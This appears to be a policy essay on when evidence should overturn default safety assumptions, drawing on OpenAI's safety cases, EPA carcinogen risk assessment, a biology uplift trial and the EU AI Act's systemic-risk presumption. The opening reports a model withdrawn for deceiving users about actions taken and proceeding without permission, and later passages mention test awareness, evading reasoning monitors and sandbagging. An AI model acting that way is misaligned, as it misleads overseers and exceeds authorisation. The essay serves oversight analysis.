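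GPT-6.1 Astra got worse without such an obvious change in the type of task. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier. It was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI found the problem because it tested the new model instead of relying on the old one's record, and it scrapped the release.

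An old model's record is most useful when the developer trained the new model in a similar way and will give it similar tasks and access, and when the old model had real opportunities to misbehave. Reviewers must also be able to detect misbehaviour in the new model as well as they could in the old one. This is harder with more capable models. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

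OpenAI used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August 2026. That evidence supports the large run only if alignment doesn't deteriorate as training runs get larger. A developer could check this by measuring alignment in runs of several sizes and predicting the next result before seeing it.

A developer should be quicker to assume that a new model shares its predecessor's safety problems than its good behavior. If the old model deceived its users, the developer should presume that the new one may do so too until it has found the cause and removed it. If that presumption is wrong, the result is some unnecessary testing, whereas relying on a predecessor's good behavior could leave a dangerous model without adequate protections.

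### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each new level of capability.

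Several of the guidelines protect assumptions that a safety case would otherwise take for granted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set specific thresholds for blocking progress. Those thresholds would mark the point at which a safety case can no longer assume that test results are informative. Automated graders should also not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the people and systems that read that reasoning.

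Other guidelines concern the people who judge the case. According to thezvi, they include dissents as pre-mortems, in which staff imagine a run has gone wrong and explain why. Pre-mortems are a practical way to find defeaters. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve a run. thezvi would add the board and some technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management.

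thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is wary of relying on a list of known risks. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Otherwise the claim that a model has no record of misalignment could depend on how well the safeguards worked, and a developer that used the claim to justify weaker safeguards would be removing the reason for the clean record.

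Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects to what he sees as OpenAI's default, that its reinforcement learning must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. He would allow training only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. No developer can give an absolute guarantee, but he is right that the guidelines need to specify whether training goes ahead if the evidence is inconclusive. A rule that training stops unless the safety case reaches a stated level of confidence would put the burden of persuasion on the company.

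OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets a default that depends on the stage of development. During training, "when alignment is less certain", OpenAI relies more heavily on containing and monitoring the model. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as staff, and then the public, gain access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

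This is close to presuming misalignment at first and gradually replacing that presumption with evidence. But OpenAI relies more on alignment just as the model gains more opportunities to cause harm, and much of the early evidence comes from an environment without live internet access. Each review therefore needs an argument that good behaviour in the last setting will continue in the next, much as a developer needs an argument for applying one model's record to another.

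### Criticism from safety engineering

Researchers who study safety in established industries think AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly defend a decision to deploy a finished model. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the argument. A developer whose only evidence is that it found no problems in a finished model has a much weaker case.

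They also criticize how some AI safety cases handle claims. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument explaining the connection. Unstated assumptions enter at this step, and an undercutting defeater can't target a step that nobody has written down.

Feakins and colleagues also ask whether the track record of safety cases themselves carries over to AI. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues, among others, cite the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation when proposing them for AI. That history is not a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI if developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

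The comparison with aerospace is limited because engineers can often calculate how a change to an engine will affect its strength, while AI developers usually can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. AI safety cases therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model, but they should still cover training. Apollo's assessment of whether training encouraged subversion will provide some of the evidence that Feakins and colleagues find missing.

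OpenAI's guidelines similarly require documentation before training continues, but they apply only to reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case into separate parts for each stage. An assumption made during training, such as that the model's reasoning will remain readable, may fail only after release. If the release team never saw the assumption the training team wrote down, nobody may be responsible for checking it.

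The deeper worry is that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made, which safety engineers call paper safety. Feakins and colleagues see a similar concern in the work of Ryan Greenblatt, who criticizes safety cases for AI and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. A good safety case also needs that evidence, and its argument helps reviewers see which evidence is missing. But if a company would go ahead whatever the case concluded, its staff would do more good by looking for signs of danger strong enough to change the decision.

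## What evidence should displace a default: lessons from chemical risk assessment

Since the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to decide how much evidence should change its default assumptions about cancer-causing chemicals. AI companies have faced the same problem with AI for only a few years. The EPA's scientific advisers urged it to publish a standard for setting defaults aside, and the agency later tried to do without such a standard. In 2000 a federal court ruled against the EPA for keeping a default that the agency had concluded was wrong for the chemical in question.

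### Why regulators of carcinogens needed defaults

Animal experiments can measure cancer rates only between about 1% and 50%. Regulators worry about risks closer to one in a million, so they must estimate effects up to 10,000 times smaller than an experiment can detect. The National Research Council's *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of the EPA's methods requested by Congress, separates this problem from ordinary measurement error. Better instruments can show how much of a pollutant people breathe, but regulators often don't know whether a chemical has a safe dose.

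The EPA fills this gap with a linear default. At low doses, it assumes that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, so only a dose of zero has no risk. Suppose 100 units of a chemical cause cancer in 10% of animals. A straight line from that point down to zero puts the dose with a one-in-a-million cancer risk at 0.001 units. If the chemical is harmless below 10 units, people could safely take in 10,000 times that dose.

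The committee gave three reasons for the linear default. First, the linear model had substantial support in data and theory, and no alternative had enough support to replace it for most carcinogens. Second, it was more cautious than most plausible alternatives. Third, the committee made a policy judgement that a regulator who doesn't know which model is right should choose a cautious one. A fixed rule also stopped officials from picking a model for each chemical according to whether regulating it was politically convenient.

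The default can be badly wrong in a particular case. Many rats that breathed formaldehyde at 14.3 parts per million developed nasal cancer. A straight line from that result predicted 37 tumours at 5.6 parts per million and 15 at 2 parts per million, but researchers found two and none, respectively. They could test these doses directly, whereas for most chemicals the disagreement is about doses too low for any experiment to test.

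### The 1994 committee and the unwritten standard

The EPA's 1986 guidelines allowed a model other than the default if there was "adequate evidence" that a chemical caused cancer in a different way. This put the burden of persuasion on whoever wanted to drop the default, but the agency had never explained what counted as adequate. In practice it seemed to wait for a consensus among knowledgeable scientists, and it relied on its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to say when one existed.

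The National Research Council's 1994 committee recommended that the EPA keep its defaults, label each one, explain the reasons for it and consider publishing more formal criteria for departing from it. Without criteria, companies could not know which studies would persuade the agency or when to submit them, and officials could abandon a default whenever it became inconvenient. Criteria applied too rigidly would turn the defaults into fixed rules. The committee proposed no criteria, partly because its members disagreed and partly because it considered the choice a matter of policy.

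Its account of past decisions gives some idea of what the unwritten standard required:

| Chemical | Evidence against the default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unleaded petrol and several solvents | Kidney tumours in male rats seemed to depend on a protein that people lack in detectable amounts | The EPA stopped using these tumours to estimate human risk |
| Methylene chloride | Human tissue seemed to make less of the harmful breakdown product than mouse tissue | The EPA cut its risk estimate about ninefold |
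| Trichloroethylene | Liver tumours in mice might arise in a way that affects people much less | The Board found the theory "plausible but unproven", and the default stayed |
| Dioxin | Its effects seemed to begin when it bound to a receptor, which cast doubt on the linear model | The Board shared the doubt but saw no scientific basis for a new estimate |

In the dioxin case, critics had a good objection to the default but no well-supported replacement. The Board said the true risk could be higher or lower than the linear estimate. Such an objection shows that a regulator knows less than it thought, which is a poor reason to relax a precaution.

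The kidney decision was narrow. A chemical had to meet every criterion on the EPA's list to qualify, and even then the EPA allowed that it might cause cancer in some other way. Some researchers still argued later that the rat protein might only carry toxic substances to the kidney, and that people might have other proteins that do the same.

For methylene chloride, the EPA replaced a simple, cautious model with a detailed biological one. Later studies found uncertainties in the new model's inputs that the agency had not considered. At least one suggested that an equally cautious use of the new model would have raised the risk estimate. An AI developer can make the same mistake by replacing a rough, cautious assumption with a detailed analysis that uses best guesses instead of equally cautious inputs.

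### Finkel against McClellan and North

The committee's members disagreed about whether caution should influence the decision to drop a default. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argued that it should. He wanted the EPA to find out which models knowledgeable scientists considered plausible, then adopt the one that tended to give the highest risk estimates. A new model would replace it only if persuasive evidence, reflected in a general scientific consensus, showed that the new model had become the most cautious plausible one. Evidence for a safe dose would therefore not displace the linear model while that model remained plausible.

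Finkel placed this standard between proof beyond reasonable doubt, which would let a single dissenter block any change, and the balance of evidence, which might force the agency to change its mind repeatedly. He compared the choice to catching a plane. A traveller who may face either no queue or a 20-minute one will allow more time than the average wait, because arriving late is much worse than arriving early.

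He also argued on statistical grounds that when a quantity cannot be negative and is very uncertain, a few high values can pull the average far above the median. If the median risk is *X* and the standard error is a factor of 10 in either direction, the average is about 14*X*. An agency that uses the median because it seems neutral will greatly underestimate the expected harm.

Finkel expected his rule to become less burdensome over time. Regulators could keep the chance of underestimating a risk constant, and as research reduced the uncertainty, the gap between the cautious estimate and the best estimate would shrink. He thought studies that might show a chemical was safer than assumed got more money and attention than studies that might show it was more dangerous. A cautious default made use of this, because people were already inclined to do the research that would correct it.

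Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in the National Research Council's *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults but objected to using caution as the test for displacing them. Under Finkel's rule, a better-supported model that gave a lower estimate would be rejected in favor of any cautious model that scientists still found plausible. They expected this to discourage research and keep risk estimates at the level the defaults had set. For formaldehyde, the upper estimate of cancer risk at one part per million had fallen from 1.6% to 0.28% and then to 0.033% as researchers used better measurements of how much reached the tissue.

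McClellan and North also thought the official in charge, rather than the assessors, should decide how much caution to add, so they wanted assessors to report each plausible model and how likely it was. If assessors instead report a single number based on cautious assumptions, whoever chose the assumptions has in effect made the policy.

Suppose scientists put an 80% probability on a chemical being harmless at low doses and 20% on the linear model. Finkel would keep the linear default. McClellan and North would give both possibilities to the official, who might still restrict the chemical. The 20% chance of danger is well above the 4.8% cut-off used earlier, so it justifies the precaution.

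Their approach is better when the decision-maker can be trusted to weigh both kinds of error, partly because it avoids compounding cautious assumptions. Finkel's is safer when the person reading the report has a strong interest in the lenient answer. A company deciding whether to release its own model is closer to the second case, so it needs to write its standard for displacing a default before the results arrive, even if its testers report probabilities.

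### Examining the data first

Under the guidelines published as the EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), assessors begin with a critical analysis of all the relevant information, then use a default where critical information is missing or too uncertain. Previously, they began with a default and asked whether the evidence justified leaving it.

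When nobody has studied how a chemical causes cancer, assessors proceed as before, treating tumours in animals as relevant to people and assuming that risk is proportional to dose. They also use this linear approach when the evidence supports it. If the evidence fits both the default and a biological model, they report results from both. Quick screening assessments may rely much more heavily on defaults, including worst-case ones.

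Members of the public asked the EPA for criteria for departing from a default. The agency replied in its *Summary Response to Public Comments* that the new starting point "obviates a direct response" to such requests. It also declined to give step-by-step criteria for using a default, which it considered "neither possible nor desirable" given the variety of data and decisions.

This reply avoids the difficulty. Whichever step comes first, an assessor still has to decide whether the information on a chemical is sufficient to do without the default, and that decision needs a standard. The new order encourages assessors to read the evidence before applying a rule. But it also makes it less clear which side should prevail when the evidence is middling, because neither side starts with the burden of persuasion. Two assessors could read the same studies and disagree about whether a gap remained,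 while both followed the guidelines.

### "Clearly superior", and the chemicals nobody tested

Four years later, the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed a more definite standard. It recommended that the EPA replace a default only when an alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default. The EPA would therefore keep the linear default if scientists thought a safe dose only slightly more likely than not. It would replace the default if they found the evidence for a safe dose much stronger, even if a few still considered the linear model possible.

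The standard therefore requires more than the balance of evidence but less than Finkel's rule. It compares the support for the two assumptions and does not require the new one to be cautious. It would probably have led to the same result for trichloroethylene, because a plausible but unproven theory is not clearly better than the default. "Clearly superior" is still open to argument, so the committee also wanted the EPA to develop specific criteria for particular defaults.

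The National Research Council's 2009 committee also warned about missing defaults. Chemicals without enough studies tended to drop out of risk assessments, and regulators in effect treated them as harmless. In 1994, the EPA had cancer potency estimates for only 51 of the 189 air pollutants that Congress had listed as hazardous. The earlier committee had also found that the guidelines did not explain which cadmium and nickel compounds to treat as carcinogens when assessors suspected the whole class.

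Strict treatment of tested chemicals makes this gap worse. A manufacturer whose study finds tumours faces the linear default, while one that never runs a study may face no risk estimate. The 2009 committee recommended replacing unstated assumptions with explicit ones. For an AI developer, this would mean listing the dangers it did not test for and stating what it assumes about each.

### Chloroform

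Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but leaves traces of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. In 1994, the EPA proposed a health goal of zero for chloroform because it had no data suggesting a safe dose. An expert panel later concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer at low doses. The evidence suggested that the tumours arose because chloroform killed cells, which then regrew, and not because it acted directly on DNA. By March 1998, the EPA had accepted this conclusion. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion, which included a 1,000-fold margin, then proposed 300 to protect against liver damage.

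That December the agency set the goal at zero anyway, while stating that the science behind a safe dose was "well founded". Chemical manufacturers sued under a law requiring the agency to use the best available science. They did not dispute the linear default itself. Judge Williams (2000), in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A*, writing for the court, rejected all five of the EPA's defences:

- The agency called a non-zero goal a major change. Williams replied that only the result was new, because the agency's own proposed guidelines already dropped the linear default when the evidence was sufficient.
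- It wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board, which could not finish before the legal deadline. Williams answered that it could revise its view later but had to act on the evidence it had.
- It was reconsidering how much of people's chloroform exposure came from water, which could lower the goal to 70 parts per billion. This might justify choosing 70, he wrote, but not zero.
- It claimed that the goal had no practical effect. Williams pointed out that it had demanded clean-ups of polluted sites to as little as 6 parts per billion by assuming that no dose was safe.
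- It described the zero as an interim decision and its 1998 findings as less than final. For Williams, every scientific conclusion is open to some doubt, and the law covered interim decisions too.

On the day the court heard the case, the EPA released a draft report in which the Board supported a safe dose. The agency soon stopped defending the zero goal. The court struck down the goal, and the EPA removed it from its regulations.

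In 2003, the D.C. Circuit rejected opponents' argument that the EPA had ignored the best available science when it set limits on radioactive substances in drinking water. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judges did so because the agency had relied on the most recent federal guidance on radiation. By contrast, the EPA lost the chloroform case because its decision contradicted its own findings.

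It is reasonable to want a second opinion before abandoning a long-standing precaution, and a few months' delay might have done little harm. But the EPA's displacement standard included no review period, so the agency had no deadline and could always have waited for one more report. An AI developer that wants an expert panel to confirm a result should include the panel and a deadline in the rule.

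The court's reasoning also applies when the evidence points toward danger. If a company's tests meet its own standard for treating a model as dangerous, it should not keep the model in a lower category because another study might disagree. However, courts cannot enforce most companies' promises to follow such standards. The chloroform manufacturers could hold the EPA to its standard in court because Congress had legally required the agency to use good evidence.

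### A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports the kind of study that might displace a default about AI and biology. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either language models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from genetic material. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

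These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have almost erased the gap. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to about 7 points better. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

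Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to analyse. They estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at all and a 13% chance that they at least doubled the success rate.

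Both OpenAI and Anthropic have applied biology safeguards as a precaution. If the default is that a new flagship model can give novices dangerous help, and doubling their success on a typical task would count as dangerous, the three standards treat the trial differently.

Under the 1994 recommendation, whether the trial displaces the default depends on criteria the developer published beforehand. If the developer had promised to drop the default after any randomised trial with no significant difference in completion, this trial would qualify. That would be a poor criterion, because smaller trials are even less likely to find a difference. A better one would require the whole 95% interval to lie below a stated level of help. If that level were twofold, the trial would fail because its interval extends to 2.62. It would also fail Finkel's version, because dangerous help remains plausible. McClellan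 and North would give the decision-maker the full range.

An assessor following the 2005 guidelines would begin with the trial by Hong and colleagues. For the models tested, it is better evidence than a biology quiz score because it measures what people managed to do in a laboratory. The assessor could report modest help as the central estimate and dangerous help as a serious possibility. For a newer model, critical information is missing, so the assessor would return to the default. But an assessor who considered the trial informative enough could set the default aside for that model too without breaking any stated rule.

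The "clearly superior" standard is the easiest to apply here, but it ignores how bad each mistake would be. Even for the models in the trial, the chance of dangerous help is 13%. Some people would say those odds, about seven to one, make the assumption of no dangerous help clearly more plausible. Yet 13% is well above the 4.8% cut-off, which reflects how bad each mistake would be. A developer using the standard should also require the remaining probability of danger to be below that cut-off.

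For newer models, the trial doesn't meet any sensible version of the three standards. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and later ones may give better advice, notice more mistakes or work with better tools. Users may also have become better at asking for help. The trial is still a reason to doubt that high scores on written tests translate directly into laboratory success, so a developer should lower its estimate somewhat.

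### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks

A result for an AI model goes out of date much sooner than a result for a chemical, because models and tools change within months. Chloroform is the same molecule as it was in 1994, so the EPA could spend four years learning how it causes cancer and then use the answer indefinitely.

This undermines Finkel's hope that a cautious default will become less burdensome. Each study of a chemical reduces the remaining uncertainty, but with AI, each new model brings some uncertainty back, so a developer could fund excellent research every year and still face roughly the same gap between its cautious estimate and its best one. In the examples that the 1994 committee reviewed, every departure from a default lowered the estimated risk, although the committee noted that new data could also raise it. A developer shouldn't expect the same pattern when its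 models keep becoming more capable.

AI developers therefore need answers faster than the EPA did. They could use the tiered approach that the National Research Council's 1994 committee recommended, starting with cheap, conservative tests and reserving expensive studies for cases where the result could change a decision. They could also agree in advance on a study's design and what result would count as a pass, then repeat a shorter version with each model.

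Evidence about a mechanism stays useful for longer than a result for one product. The EPA's kidney finding applied to a whole group of chemicals because the agency explained how the tumours formed and listed the criteria for belonging to the group. If further trials showed that novices fail mainly because they handle cells badly, and that written advice barely helps, a developer could apply that finding to any new model that gives only written advice. The developer would have to test again before releasing a model that watches through a camera and corrects the user's technique.

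## The EU's legal presumption of systemic risk and how a provider can rebut it

Most defaults for AI models are company policies, but the European Union has written one into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, such a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

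The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them counts as posing systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm to the public or the EU market. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

### Notifying the Commission

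*Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that a company can know the total computing power before training ends because it has to plan and allocate computing power for a large training run in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate this total before the main run begins.

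A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Pre-training that uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations is just under the threshold of 10²⁵. But under *Recital 111*, the total also includes the computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If these add 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the provider must notify the Commission.

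### The first rebuttal

With its notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. The European Commission won't accept safeguards as support for the second argument, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

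Because the notification may come before training, the provider may have to support the first argument with a forecast. For the model above, it might train smaller versions and use them to predict that the full model will score 45% on a benchmark where the best models score 80%. The Commission strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training data, expected tools and anything else that affects its abilities. The Commission doesn't name a benchmark or say how low a score must be, so providers face some of the same uncertainty as companies did under the EPA's "adequate evidence" standard.

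The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It takes into account how far the model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so compute both triggers the presumption and counts as evidence in the assessment. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission reviews its arguments, so the Act's default is strict during the review. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves seriously wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

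A provider can rebut the presumption without showing that its model is harmless. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, but newer models are far more capable in general. The provider of a similar model could now argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, even though the help is as dangerous as before. The Commission says that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level, whereas OpenAI's High threshold describes a danger that stays the same when competitors improve.

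### Designation and reassessment

Below 10²⁵ operations the default is lenient: a model has no systemic-risk duties unless someone finds that it should. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
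- the computation used, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output;
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The criterion on reach has its own presumption that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a small but popular model could therefore face designation even if none of the model's test results were alarming.

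A provider that disagrees with a designation can later ask for a reassessment, but the conditions differ from those for the first rebuttal.

| | First rebuttal | Request for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those that meet the high-impact condition, usually by crossing the compute line | Those that the Commission designated using Annex XIII |
| When | With the notification, sometimes before training | At least six months after designation, then at least six months after each refusal to lift it |
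| Operative words | "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision" |
| Likely evidence | Forecasts, early scores and technical details | New test results, or evidence that the most advanced models have moved on |
| Commission's duty | Accept or reject the arguments | Consider the request, with discretion over whether to reassess |

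The waiting period prevents providers from sending the Commission the same request every month, but a provider that obtains a decisive new study a week after designation has to wait almost half a year to use it. The requirement for new reasons is harder to interpret. A better analysis of old test results might not qualify, even if it showed that the designation was wrong from the start.

Article 52 provides no equivalent reassessment for a model that came under the duties because of its compute. If the provider gave weak arguments with its notification, or none, the article doesn't say how the provider can use stronger evidence later. Because the rebuttal may have to rely on forecasts, providers should have a second opportunity to make it once they have tested the finished model.

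### What remains after a rebuttal

Legal scholars disagree about what happens to a presumption once someone brings evidence against it. The American scholar James Bradley Thayer gave presumptions a limited role in *A Preliminary Treatise on Evidence at the Common Law* (1898). Under the theory now named after him, a presumption shifts only the burden of production and disappears once the other side produces enough evidence to support a contrary finding. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. Edmund Morgan, a later American scholar, argued that a presumption should also shift the burden of persuasion.

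Suppose a court presumes that a posted letter arrived. The sender proves that she posted it, and the addressee testifies that it never came. In Thayer's view, this testimony removes the presumption. The posting is still some evidence that the letter arrived, but the sender has to persuade the court that it did, and she loses if the court finds arrival and non-arrival equally likely. In Morgan's view, the addressee has to persuade the court that the letter didn't arrive, so he loses in that case.

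The same difference could decide an AI case. Suppose a provider submits low benchmark scores for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission concludes there is a 50% chance that the model has high-impact capabilities. Under Thayer's theory, the scores have removed the presumption, and the Commission would presumably have to show that the duties apply. Under Morgan's theory, the provider has to show that the duties don't apply, and a 50% chance isn't enough to do that.

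Article 52 mostly resembles Morgan's theory. The provider must "demonstrate" that its model is an exception, and the Commission rejects its arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" this. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, also interprets them as making the provider responsible for rebutting the presumption.

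Other wording leaves some room for Thayer's view. The guidelines give the provider the "burden of adducing evidence", which sounds like a burden of production. They also refer to whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which a provider could do without disproving it. Article 52 doesn't clearly cover a provider whose arguments are well substantiated but fall short of a demonstration, because its rule for rejection mentions both insufficient substantiation and failure to demonstrate. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the interpretation.

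Morgan's theory suits this law better. The provider has the training records and can run the tests, while the Commission may be judging a model that doesn't exist yet. If one favourable set of scores removed the presumption, a provider could choose its best results and leave the Commission to prove systemic risk. This choice doesn't settle the wider question of whether the standard for displacing a default should be higher than the one for adopting it.

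Neither theory fully describes an accepted rebuttal under the Act. In Thayer's theory, a rebutted presumption does not return, but the Commission can restore the classification if the facts change. This power suits AI models because providers often continue training them after release.

### Compute as a trigger

Compute is a convenient trigger because a provider can calculate it without testing the model, so the presumption can be in force before the first dangerous-capability test. The figure doesn't depend on testers agreeing about what counts as dangerous, and neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging by the model can lower it.

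However, training compute is a poor guide to which dangers a model poses. The guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. They use a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, and give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech. That model exceeds the threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one narrow task.

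Training compute also becomes a worse proxy for capability as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, then after three years developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model, even though larger token budgets can reveal much greater abilities.

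The presumption becomes less accurate as more models cross the threshold without being among the most advanced. If 10 models are above it and 8 of them match the best available, the presumption is right 80% of the time and rebuttals should be rare. If 50 are above it and still only 8 match the best, the presumption is right 16% of the time. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but in the second case 42 of the 50 models would be exceptions.

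*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling" when deciding how tightly to control access to a model. High compute would place a model in at least a certain tier, and other evidence could move it higher. The Act similarly lets the Commission designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, but it also lets providers of models above that threshold rebut the presumption. Allowing rebuttal is preferable when compute is the only reason to suspect a model, provided that the Commission looks for dangerous models below the threshold as actively as providers seek exemptions above it.

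### Changing the number

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a way to amend details of a law without passing a new one. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, can object. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. Recital 111 describes the original figure as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time.

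The Commission had not changed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the Act's consolidated online text. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, also left the threshold unchanged.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebuttals. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that prioritized a review of the threshold over the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would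 probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

A higher compute threshold would remove the presumption from many models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also remove it from more efficient models that may be dangerous. If the Commission raises the threshold without improving the criteria for designating models below it, it will relieve the older models without addressing the risk from the efficient ones.

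### Comparison with a model already judged safe

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe as a voluntary tool for meeting the Act's obligations. The Code's safety and security chapter allows a provider to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, and then to skip the independent external evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

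The reference model can be one whose risks the provider has fully assessed under the Code and found acceptable. The provider must know enough about that model to make the comparison and must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher, and the models must have no known difference that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

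This comparison reduces the testing but doesn't change the model's classification. In a rebuttal, the provider instead tries to show that its model is less capable than the most capable models available, whether or not anyone has judged those models safe.

Relying on a reference model is reasonable for a minor update, where repeating every test would reveal little. It is riskier after a change in training, because light benchmarks can miss new behaviour, as OpenAI found with its model for long-running tasks. Providers should also compare each new model with one that went through the full assessment, because small gains between releases add up.

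### Rebuttals and designations so far

As of early October 2026, no provider has publicly rebutted the presumption, and the Commission has not announced a decision on any rebuttal or the designation of any model below the threshold. A provider may have rebutted the presumption privately, because providers send notifications and requests for reassessment through a confidential channel.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients. The scientific panel that can recommend designations has 60 members and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's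 landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list could indirectly reveal some decisions on rebuttals. If it omitted a model that clearly used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Commission might have accepted a rebuttal, or the provider might have failed to notify the Commission.

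## Whether overturning a default should take more evidence than adopting it

Under the EU's AI Act, a model that crosses a compute threshold is subject to the systemic-risk duties unless its provider demonstrates that it is an exception. The error-cost formula gives a developer a cut-off for choosing its own defaults, but the developer still has to decide whether to use that cut-off in both directions or require more evidence before lifting a precaution.

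### Three positions

Supporters of equal standards can argue as follows:

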